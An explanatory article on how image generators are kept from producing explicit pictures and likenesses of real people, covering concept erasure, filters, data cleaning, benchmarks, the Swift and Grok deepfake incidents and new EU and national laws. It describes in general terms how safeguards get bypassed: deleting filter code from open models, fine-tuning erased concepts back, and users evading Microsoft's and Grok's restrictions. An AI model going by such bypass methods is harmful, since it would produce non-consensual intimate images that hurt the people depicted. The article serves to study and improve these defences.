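# Suppressing explicit content and real people in AI image generators: concept erasure, filters and data cleaning

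## How an image generator works and where it can be made to refuse

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The better ones can draw almost anything a user can describe, including sexual scenes and convincing fake photographs of real people. Providers try to prevent at least some of this output. They can alter a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen thing (concept erasure), put filters around the model, or keep unwanted pictures out of its training data (data cleaning).

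Explicit content means nudity and sexual activity. Much of the literature calls it NSFW ("not safe for work"), but some studies also use that label for violence and horror, which makes their figures hard to compare with the rest. A likeness is a recognisable depiction of a specific real person, clothed or not. Safeguards against either can fail by under-blocking, which lets through output the provider wanted to stop, or by over-blocking, which stops or spoils harmless output such as a medical diagram or a portrait of somebody who shares a celebrity's name.

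### From noise to picture

Most research on suppression concerns diffusion models, and much of it concerns one family, Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download it and examine its parts. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, or random speckle, from pictures. During training, a program takes a picture with its caption, adds a known amount of noise to the picture, and feeds both to a neural network, which predicts the noise. The program then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it this way on more than 2.32 billion English picture-caption pairs, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022).

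To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program subtracts a little of it, and the two steps repeat, typically about 50 times. Early passes set the rough composition, and later passes fill in the detail. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt can give a different picture each time, and a safeguard that works once may fail on the next try.

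Denoising full-size pictures takes a lot of computing. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced this by denoising a compact grid of numbers instead. They trained an encoder that compresses a picture into such a grid and a decoder that restores it with little visible loss. At a compression factor of eight, a picture 512 pixels on a side becomes a grid 64 on a side. Once the grid is denoised, the decoder converts it into a picture in a single pass. Stable Diffusion works this way, so there is no ordinary picture to inspect until the decoder has run.

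The prompt comes in through a text encoder, a separate network that turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The denoising network takes up those numbers in its cross-attention layers, for which Rombach and colleagues give this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q comes from the half-finished picture and has one row for each position in the grid. K and V come from the encoded prompt and have one row for each token. Multiplying Q by K scores every position against every token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the rows, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax then converts each position's scores into shares that add up to one, and the position receives a blend of the V rows in those shares. A patch that is turning into a hat would draw mostly on the token "hat". *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result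 as a soft alignment that determines which parts of the prompt influence which regions of the picture.

Words act on the image through cross-attention, but a model also stores what things look like in other layers. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared how a model generated two similar car pictures from different prompts. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car". The self-attention layers, through which positions in the picture exchange information, contributed car features in both cases. The same is true of nudity, which makes it hard to control a generator by restricting its vocabulary.

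How strongly the prompt counts is a separate matter. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual way of controlling it. In training they deleted the caption from a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the network then makes both predictions, and the program combines them:

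ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The noisy grid is z and the encoded prompt is c. ε(z) is the prediction without the prompt, ε(z, c) is the prediction with it, and the bracket is the difference the prompt makes. The guidance scale s multiplies that difference. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the program uses the prompted prediction. Above 1 it goes past the prompted prediction in the same direction, which is why *Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the combination "extrapolative" in that range. For example, using invented numbers, if the prediction at one point of the grid is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. Ho and Salimans, who equivalently write 1 + w in place of s, found that stronger guidance gave better individual pictures but less variety among them.

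The arithmetic also works in reverse. Schramowski and colleagues had the network make a third prediction, from a written list of unwanted things that included violence and nudity, and subtracted a term γ built from it:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ]

A threshold test sets γ to zero except at grid points where the prompt steers the image towards the listed content, so most of a harmless picture should stay unchanged.

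Some generators do not use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the chatbot's own model. OpenAI classes it as autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output as a sequence in which each element depends on the ones before. Findings about the inner layers of Stable Diffusion may not carry over to such a model, but a provider can intervene at largely the same points.

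### One request, five places to stop it

Suppose someone asks for a photograph of a well-known actress beside a swimming pool. The provider has had two chances to affect the result before the request arrives.

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. If the provider removes nude pictures, or pictures with a particular actress's name in the caption, the model has less material from which to learn nudity or her likeness. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the first version on a collection that labelled explicit pictures but kept them. For version 2.0 they filtered such pictures out and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor), according to Gandikota and colleagues. The filtering did not affect the text encoder, which had already been trained separately.

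The provider can also adjust the model's weights after training, using concept erasure. This often means training the model further against its own predictions for the unwanted concept, and it takes far less computation than retraining from scratch. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed nine methods that retrain or edit part of the model. The fastest took about a minute on a single graphics processor and the slowest about ten hours.

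When the user submits a request, an input filter can check the prompt and any uploaded picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two such checks. A language model screens the request before it goes to the generator, and a monitoring model then examines all the text and pictures that arrive there. A filter might reject the actress's name, or it might pass the request because the user hasn't asked for anything indecent.

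If the request passes, guidance can steer the picture while it forms, so the user gets an altered picture instead of a refusal. When Schramowski and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion away from nudity, their medium setting tended to put a bikini on the figure, and the stronger settings added more clothing, up to a dress.

The output filter comes last and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The first Stable Diffusion came with one, a classifier that substituted a black rectangle for any picture it flagged. OpenAI's monitoring model does a similar job on the company's service.

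OpenAI tested its combined safeguards on prompts it wrote to provoke forbidden pictures. For the sexual prompts, the larger of its two Images 2.5 models returned a harmless picture 10.4% of the time, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and a forbidden picture got through in 0.52% of cases. Across all categories, the model returned a harmless picture 77.0% of the time. The safeguards blocked most sexual prompts, so the figures don't show what the generator would have drawn for them. The figures also don't measure how often the safeguards block ordinary requests, because the test set had none.

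Who can remove these safeguards depends on where the model runs. Users can reach a hosted model only through the provider's service, but anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, run them and change them.

| Safeguard | Who can remove it from a hosted model | Who can remove it from an open-weights model |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | The provider, by further training | Nobody can switch it off, but any user can fine-tune the model on new pictures |
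| Concept erasure | The provider, by going back to the old weights | Any user can fine-tune, or look for an unedited copy |
| Input filter | The provider | Any user |
| Safety guidance | The provider | Any user |
| Output filter | The provider | Any user |

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. The right-hand column is split because filters and guidance are program code that runs alongside the weights, and whoever runs the code can edit it. Gandikota and colleagues give this as their main reason for putting the safeguard into the weights, and Chen and colleagues conclude that add-on methods may be unsuitable for open models. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues tested the generator on lexica.art, a public website that offered Stable Diffusion, with requests for pictures that they knew the official output filter would withhold. The site produced the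 pictures, apparently without restriction. The site's operator could decide whether to run the filter, so visitors did not need to remove it themselves.

A user of a hosted model can still try to evade a filter by changing the wording of a prompt. The provider can respond by updating the filter, but it cannot do this for a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

### Measuring what gets through

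To compare safeguards, researchers need a fixed set of prompts and a way to judge thousands of pictures. The usual set is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues published with their guidance method. They searched lexica.art, which kept a library of prompts from real users, for 26 keywords and phrases covering seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they took the prompts behind the top 250 pictures. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

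An automatic scorer of offensive language rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced pictures from them that the researchers' detectors classed as inappropriate 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found a weak link between toxic wording and explicit pictures. When they ran 500 highly toxic prompts from the message board 4chan, human judges marked only 23% of the resulting pictures as NSFW. Many of the posts were opinions that described little to draw. A filter that looks for offensive words would block all of the 4chan prompts but allow most of those in I2P.

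I2P is also only partly a test for nudity. Chen and colleagues generated one picture per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three people label each. The judges found nudity in 15.5% of the pictures, violence in 10.1% and horror in 20.7%; 41.0% showed at least one of the three. The "unsafe" output that a paper reports on I2P may therefore be mostly violence and horror. None of the seven categories covers the likeness of real people, so a good score doesn't measure how a model handles them.

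Most studies of nudity use NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. Gandikota and colleagues ran it over one picture per I2P prompt and counted 796 pictures with exposed parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0, which was trained on cleaned data, and 134 after their own erasure method. Such counts depend on the criteria used. Schramowski and colleagues, for example, used the same detector but counted only exposed genitals.

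The detector also makes mistakes. NudeNet agreed with the human labels collected by Chen and colleagues 81.8% of the time. Only 16% of the pictures in their collection contained nudity, so a useless program that declared every picture clean would have scored 84%, which is a reason to distrust accuracy as a measure. Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet raised too many false alarms for male genitals and checked those cases by hand. Schramowski and colleagues used a second, broader detector as well, and found that it flagged some unobjectionable pictures. Their strongest setting left 9% of pictures classed as inappropriate, and they put the detectors' false-alarm rate at roughly the same level. Once a safeguard gets down to that range, the count may reflect the detector's errors more than the generator's output.

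### Why most blocks can be mistakes

False alarms matter even more in daily use, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. If its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 2% of the rest, it stops 4,750 harmful requests and 19,900 harmless ones.

| Invented example | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
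| 5,000 harmful requests | 4,750 | 250 |
| 995,000 harmless requests | 19,900 | 975,100 |

Of the 24,650 requests the filter blocks, 19,900 are harmless, so about four in five blocks are mistakes, even though both of the filter's error rates look small.

Raising the catch rate hardly reduces the share of blocks that are mistaken. A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests instead of 95% misses 50 instead of 250, which may well be worthwhile, but four in five of its blocks are still wrong. Cutting the share of harmless requests it blocks from 2% to 0.2% lowers the mistaken share to about three in ten. In practice, improving one rate tends to worsen the other, since a stricter filter usually blocks more harmful and harmless requests alike.

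OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company generates 4 billion pictures a week. If the invented rates applied to that many requests, the filter would miss a million harmful ones every week and block nearly 80 million harmless ones. These figures give only a sense of scale, because nobody outside the company knows the real rates and the 4 billion refers to finished pictures rather than requests.

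Test sets can easily hide the problem, because researchers fill them with prompts that are likely to cause trouble. If the same invented filter received a million requests, half of them harmful, it would correctly block 475,000 harmful requests and mistakenly block 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in fifty would be wrong.

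## Why explicit pictures and real people are suppressed

People can judge whether a filter has blocked the wrong picture only after the provider has decided which pictures to block. Discussions of "unsafe" image generators often fail to distinguish between explicit pictures of nobody in particular, explicit pictures of a real person, and non-sexual pictures of a real person. The reasons for suppressing each kind differ, and so does the law.

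### Invented bodies, real bodies and real faces

An explicit picture of an invented adult exposes no real person. In most Western countries adults may lawfully make and view such pictures, within national limits on obscene or extreme material. Providers block them mainly to protect their business. Children and people at work use their services, app stores and payment companies have their own rules about pornography, and many companies don't want their brand attached to it. Some users also get nudity they didn't ask for. In the I2P tests, Stable Diffusion sometimes turned inoffensive wording into pictures that detectors classed as inappropriate.

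The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the bloc's AI Act, treats child sexual abuse material as a grave threat even when it is wholly synthetic, because it risks normalising sexual violence against children. This gives providers a reason to be cautious about adult nudity too, since a model that has learned to draw naked adults and clothed children may be able to combine the two. An invented figure also has no real age, so a filter can judge only how old it looks.

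Non-consensual intimate images are realistic sexual or nude pictures of identifiable people, made or shared without their consent. They are suppressed mainly because they harm the people depicted. The Regulation classes such material as sexual violence and abuse, mainly against women, and lists damage to dignity, autonomy and private life, with possibly lasting psychological effects. These harms can occur even when viewers know the picture is fake, so an "AI-generated" label would address deception but leave the person just as exposed. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says that removing pictures afterwards, or being open about their origin, is "not nearly enough".

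A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording of a person that was made or altered with AI. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives estimates that up to 95% of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornographic images and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. The first number depends heavily on what counts as a deepfake. It can't mean that 95% of AI pictures of people are pornographic, because a single company generates billions of pictures a week. The second number is more useful here because it indicates who is harmed.

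Non-sexual pictures of real people are mostly lawful, and many are valuable. Newspapers, satirists and biographers have long depicted people without asking them. One reason to suppress some of these pictures is that they can deceive people, especially around elections. In August 2024 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, posted AI-made pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, and Swift cited them when she endorsed his opponent. The other main reason is that people have rights in their own likeness, which has commercial value. An actor can charge for appearing in an advertisement, but a generator can produce the advertisement without the actor. Providers also have their own reputations to protect, since news reports about a fake may name the company whose generator made it.

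| Picture | Main reasons to suppress it | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, invented adult | Child users, business partners' rules, reputation | Lawful for adults in most Western countries, with national limits |
| Sexual, child (real or invented) | Child protection | Criminal in many countries, including when synthetic |
| Explicit, real adult without consent | Harm to the person depicted | Sharing is a crime in a growing number of countries, and making it is a crime in fewer |
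| Non-sexual, real person | Deception, rights in one's likeness, reputation | Mostly lawful, unless it defames, defrauds or exploits the person commercially |

A safeguard that works for one row may do little for another. A model can still produce a fake endorsement if it cannot draw nudity, or pornography if it doesn't recognise any celebrity's name.

### The Taylor Swift images, January 2024

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift spread from 4chan to the social network X. One post reportedly had more than 47 million views before X removed it. Graphika, a firm that studies disinformation, traced the pictures to a 4chan community. Members of a group on the messaging service Telegram had also been discussing ways round the existing safeguards on Microsoft's image tools, Designer and Bing Image Creator.

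Microsoft changed Designer in response. X promised to suspend accounts that spread the pictures, but users kept reposting them, so on 27 January the company blocked searches for Swift's name, then restored them two days later. The block was clearly too broad, since it also stopped people who were looking for her music or for news about the incident, but it was defensible for such a short period.

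Within days, four US senators from both parties introduced a bill to let victims sue people who made or possessed such "digital forgeries" with intent to distribute them. In February 2024 the European Union agreed on a directive requiring member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes. Neither measure targeted the companies that make image generators.

Swift's fame made an unusually fast response possible. Her name was an obvious term to search for and block, her fans flooded the relevant hashtags with ordinary concert pictures, and Microsoft's chief executive had to answer questions about her on television. Even so, The Verge reported in August 2025 that Grok Imagine, a picture and video tool from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced explicit images and videos of her from an otherwise innocuous request.

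### Grok, 2025–2026

Grok, the chatbot of xAI (now SpaceXAI), also answers posts on Musk's social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In May 2025, cases surfaced of users getting Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. By late December this had become a trend, and some users were also asking for sexualised poses, blood and bruises.

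Several groups tried to measure how often Grok was used to make sexualised pictures of people. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, examined 20,000 pictures that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. In 2% of them, the people appeared to be 18 or younger, and 30 of those pictures showed young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Reuters counted 102 attempts to have Grok put women in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January. An analysis reported by Bloomberg, covering 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, estimated that Grok produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified pictures an hour, 84 times the rate of the five biggest deepfake websites combined.

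Reuters counted requests rather than finished pictures, and the hourly figure combines suggestive pictures with nude ones, so neither gives the number of non-consensual intimate images in the strict sense. The material on Grok's separate website and app was more graphic. AI Forensics recovered 800 items from them and judged that almost a tenth were photorealistic depictions of very young people in sexual activity.

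On 9 January the company limited the Grok account on X to posting generated pictures for paying subscribers, but everyone could still use the editing button on X and the separate app. On 14 January xAI announced that X users could no longer have Grok alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Later that month, CBS News found that verified X users, and users of the separate app and website, still could. By 19 March only paying subscribers could use the picture feature on the app and website. In June, Grok was still producing and hosting sexual deepfakes.

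One difficulty was that the same generator was available through several routes, and the company restricted these one at a time. Requiring a subscription may have reduced use and made users easier to identify, but it didn't restrict content, so subscribers could still ask for the same pictures as before.

Governments reacted faster than they had in 2024, and this time they went after the company that ran the generator.

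| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok, the first country to do so; restored access on 1 February |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Suspended access; restored it on 23 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Opened an investigation |
| 14 January | Attorney general of California | Opened an investigation |
| 16 January | Philippines | Blocked Grok; lifted the block on 21 January |
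| 23 January | 35 US state attorneys general | Called on xAI to stop the sexual deepfakes |
| 26 January | European Commission | Announced an investigation |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors, with Europol | Searched X's offices in Paris |
| June | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Found that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law |

The three Asian blocks lasted between five days and about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after the company added safeguards or promised to. Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Paris prosecutors summoned him to a hearing in April, but he did not attend. Irish police had 244 investigations open by March, about half of them into child sexual abuse material. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a private lawsuit, as did three teenagers in Tennessee, the British MP Jess Asato and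 others.

The Swift pictures depended on a generator that could already produce a celebrity's likeness. With Grok, the user supplied the photograph, so the victim could be anyone who had ever posted one, even if her face and name weren't in the training data. Blocking a list of names therefore offers much less protection, and prevention depends mostly on safeguards against undressing people or on checks of the uploaded picture.

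### What the European Union has banned

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited AI practices. Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, added two more, which have applied since 2 December. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, except for activities that national law permits, such as criminal investigations.

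Consent must be explicit, informed and specific to the picture, so agreeing to one nude picture does not cover another. "Realistic" refers to how the person's face, voice or body appears, so a lifelike nude of a real politician would count even if it were set on the moon, but a cartoon of the politician would not. Manipulation counts only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or changes the nature of the sexual activity, so the ban does not cover brightening an existing nude photograph or changing its background. Medical imaging and clothes-fitting apps are also outside the ban if they expose nothing intimate or have the person's consent, and doctors have an allowance for treating patients who cannot consent.

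The listed intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The European Union expressly excluded realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. Its prohibition therefore appears not to cover the kind of picture that made Grok notorious that same year, in which a stranger puts a real woman into an ordinary bikini, although it could cover a transparent bikini. Other laws may still apply to the ordinary bikini picture, including data protection law and national rights to one's image. Canadian MPs faced the same problem in spring 2026, when they amended a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" pictures but voted down a proposal to include sexualised or humiliating contexts such as transparent swimwear or bruises.

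The ban binds providers, who place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service, and deployers, who use one. For providers there are two routes to a violation:

- The system is intended to produce the prohibited material.
- The system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce it without "significant technical modification", and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

The first route covers a website that advertises undressing. The second covers a general image generator, but only if every part of the condition holds. A one-off result would not meet the condition because it is not reproducible, and neither would the capability alone if the safeguards were good enough. The Regulation states that it should not stop anyone from developing the technical ability to generate images.

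Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A design studio that makes lawful advertisements with a poorly protected generator is not liable for the provider's omissions, and neither is someone who gets a prohibited picture by accident.

The new rules probably do not bind private individuals, although Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a Swedish commentary, writes that they do. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would therefore normally fall under national criminal law, if there is a suitable offence, rather than the AI Act.

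### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

Under recital 12 in the preamble, safeguards are reasonable if they suit the particular system, and adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This is more lenient than Article 5, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so providers can't be sure how much weight courts will give to "sufficiently reduce".

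There is no numerical threshold either. A regulator could call the 0.52% failure rate in OpenAI's test of sexual prompts state of the art, or point out that it would still let through a lot of pictures over a very large number of attempts. Because the standard follows the state of the art, a filter that passes in 2026 may fail later simply because other companies have built better ones.

Recital 12 gives examples of what the safeguards could include:

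- data cleaning;
- refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests;
- safe prompt design and controls on output;
- filters and classifiers for content, and guardrails on prompts while the system runs;
- usage restrictions, detection of abuse, and a procedure for people to report pictures and have the provider act.

Concept erasure is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, so a provider could argue that editing nudity out of a model's weights is as much a technical measure as filtering. The provider would have to show that the edit works, including against circumvention it could reasonably foresee. It would also have a continuing duty to correct misuse that it observes or hears about. Because a provider cannot update copies that people have already downloaded, the Regulation requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system,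 including open-source release.

The words "without significant technical modification" matter most for open models, and the Regulation does not define them. Deleting the few lines of code that run an output filter is technically trivial, so the phrase probably would not protect the developer of a generator that had no other safeguard. Collecting pictures and fine-tuning the weights on them is a better candidate for a significant modification. The harder case is when someone has already done the fine-tuning and published it as a small add-on file. Training the add-on took substantial work, but thousands of other users can then load it in a minute without any skill. Developers of open models have much more to worry about if regulators judge by the user's effort than if they judge by how much the weights have changed.

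Alexandersson points to a related uncertainty over whether a file of model weights alone counts as an AI system, since Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain AI systems. The original developer who uploads only the weights may be in a different position from a company that builds them into a working app. Publishing a tool for free is no defence, because the Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited practices. Someone who fine-tunes a lawful open model to undress people, or makes an add-on for that purpose, becomes responsible as a provider.

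In July 2026, Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, described tests by AI Forensics on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Seven of the nine leading image tools there undressed a woman in response to a plain request, without any modification to the tools. Such tools would seem to meet the first half of the test for general generators, so whether the ban applied to them would depend on whether they had adequate safeguards.

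The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

### Fines and the first days of the ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 7% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

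For small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act uses the *lower* of the two amounts. This protects start-ups from ruinous penalties, but many undressing sites are presumably small businesses too. A site with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000. Losing its place in app stores and search results could well hurt it more.

National authorities enforce the ban together with the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The AI Office alone handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X seems to fit both categories. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its decisions.

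On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services.

Little had changed by the end of that week. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) describes an audit, first reported by WIRED, in which the researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis could reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites from at least two EU countries. They uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten. Eight sites removed items of clothing, and six fully undressed the figure without payment. The only safeguard the researchers found was a box users tick to confirm they have consent, which falls well short of the reliable proof of consent that the Regulation expects from such services. The audit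 came too early to show whether enforcement will work, but it does show that sites of this kind did not withdraw on their own when the law took effect.

### Making a picture and sharing one

Most other laws in this area target the person who misuses a generator. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) reports that many countries punish distributing sexual deepfakes of adults, and a smaller but growing number also punish creating them. Some of the countries that punish creation require proof that there was no consent, but not proof of the offender's motive.

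In the US, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, non-consensual intimate images of an identifiable person, including AI-made ones. The penalty is up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since May 2026, online platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not prohibit making such an image and keeping it, nor does it require developers of image generators to prevent this. Some states go further. Florida punishes generating a sexual deepfake without consent with up to five years in prison, and Minnesota has a law against the undressing tools themselves. Techdirt reports that Musk's company is fighting the Minnesota law in court.

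As Bailie explains, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to deliberately create or request an intimate image of another person, unless that person consented or the accused reasonably believed they had. Only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, can try the offence. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, the government announced that it would bring the offence into force and planned to ban undressing apps. Scotland and Northern Ireland have consulted on similar offences.

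| Jurisdiction | What it punishes, for sexual deepfakes of adults | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Creating | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | 3 years |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting; more if the offender also made or altered the picture | 6 years; 7 years |
| Canada | Distributing, and in some circumstances threatening to | 10 years |
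| Ireland | Distributing with intent to harm or recklessness about harm | 7 years |
| Netherlands | Producing or possessing; distributing | 1 year; 2 years |
| United States (federal) | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |

EU member states have until June 2027 to comply with the directive on violence against women, which sets minimum rules on sharing sexual deepfakes and threatening to share them. The directive does not cover deepfakes that someone makes but shows to no one. Dutch law covers these too, but the directive does not require other member states to do the same.

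Whether the law criminalises creating a picture or only sharing it matters for image generators. If only sharing is an offence, a provider can argue that the wrong happens later, on a social network, and that moderation belongs there. That argument is much harder to make if creating the picture is already a crime, because the generator is then the tool that completes it. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on the ban, defended it on similar grounds. Kitson quotes him as saying that victims used to have to seek a remedy after discovering a picture, and "now we are stopping it at source".

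### Rights in a face, and the providers' own rules

The law on non-sexual likenesses is much less settled. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and appearance, but the details vary. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, proposed a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Denmark has prepared amendments to its copyright law that would give people more control over AI imitations of their faces and voices. Bailie calls the approach novel and notes a continuing debate over whether such a right belongs in copyright law, and whether people need it at all.

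In the meantime, providers decide most of these cases by their own rules, which have become looser in some ways and stricter in others. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, released in 2023, declined requests that named a public figure. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, but tried to block erotic content and photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. In October 2025, its usage policies added a general rule against using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

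Unlike a blanket ban on names, an opt-out allows satire and commentary by default. But the person depicted has to know about the scheme and apply to each company separately. The opt-out was also open only to public figures. That makes some sense for a generator working from names alone, since it is unlikely to know what a private person looks like, but it doesn't protect a private person whose photograph somebody else uploads.

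Google's December 2024 policy for its generative AI products banned non-consensual intimate images and content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allowed for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic exceptions. It also prohibited impersonating someone to deceive others without disclosing it. That wording allowed a fake portrait if it was openly labelled, but not if it was passed off as a photograph.

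xAI had a written rule too. Its acceptable use policy prohibited depicting real people in a pornographic manner, and it was already in force in August 2025, when Grok Imagine produced the explicit videos of Swift.

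## The case for erasing concepts from the model

Supporters of concept erasure want the safeguard in the model's weights because users who download a model can easily remove its filters. Gandikota and colleagues cite an August 2022 tutorial on how to remove the output filter from the first version of Stable Diffusion in five seconds.

Retraining on cleaned data also puts a safeguard into the weights, but it's a slow and expensive way to fix a problem that a developer discovers after training. A training run that costs as much as Stable Diffusion 2.0's is too expensive to repeat often enough to find out which change in the data caused which change in the images. Erasure starts from the finished model and needs little more than the name of the concept to remove.

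Concept erasure also works on material that has been online for years. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares it with "cloaking", in which people subtly alter their pictures to mislead any model that trains on them. Cloaking protects only pictures their owners have not yet posted, whereas a developer can erase what a model has already learned.

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the introduction, they claimed only that users cannot *easily* circumvent it. If the stronger claim is true, a developer can safely publish the weights, as the paper concludes. The weaker claim means only that undoing the safeguard takes more work than deleting a few lines of code. The stronger claim was open to doubt from the start, because the method removes a concept by fine-tuning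 and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again. Researchers have since tested it by trying to bring erased concepts back, often successfully.

### From a probability to a training target

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Its derivation begins with the pictures that the edited model ought to produce. Let P\*(x) be the original model's probability of producing picture x, and let P\*(c|x) be the probability that x shows the unwanted concept c, such as nudity. The edited model should produce x with probability

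P(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c|x)^η

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, one with a 0.9 probability of showing nudity and the other with a 0.01 probability. At η = 1, the formula divides the first picture's probability by 0.9 and the second's by 0.01, so the harmless picture becomes 90 times as likely as the nude one. At η = 2, it becomes 8,100 times as likely.

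Nobody can calculate such probabilities for every possible picture, but a diffusion model doesn't need them. It needs only the direction in which a small change would make a noisy picture more probable, which is the gradient (∇) of the logarithm of the probability. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Bayes' rule then replaces P\*(c|x) with P\*(x|c)·P\*(c)/P\*(x), and P\*(c) drops out because it is the same for every picture:

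∇ log P(x) = ∇ log P\*(x) − η[∇ log P\*(x|c) − ∇ log P\*(x)]

The original network can supply everything on the right. At any given noise level, its noise prediction equals this gradient multiplied by a fixed negative number. That number is the same in every term, so it cancels, leaving the training target:

ε(x, c, t) ← ε\*(x, t) − η[ε\*(x, c, t) − ε\*(x, t)]

Here t is the denoising step, ε\* is the original network's prediction, and the arrow means "train towards". The bracketed term, taken from classifier-free guidance, is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. ESD subtracts a multiple of this difference instead of adding it as guidance does.

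At one point in the grid, the original network might predict 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it. At η = 1, the edited model is trained to predict 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4 with the prompt. Guidance magnifies this change during image generation. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's final prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7, and the edited model's is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.6) = −4.3.

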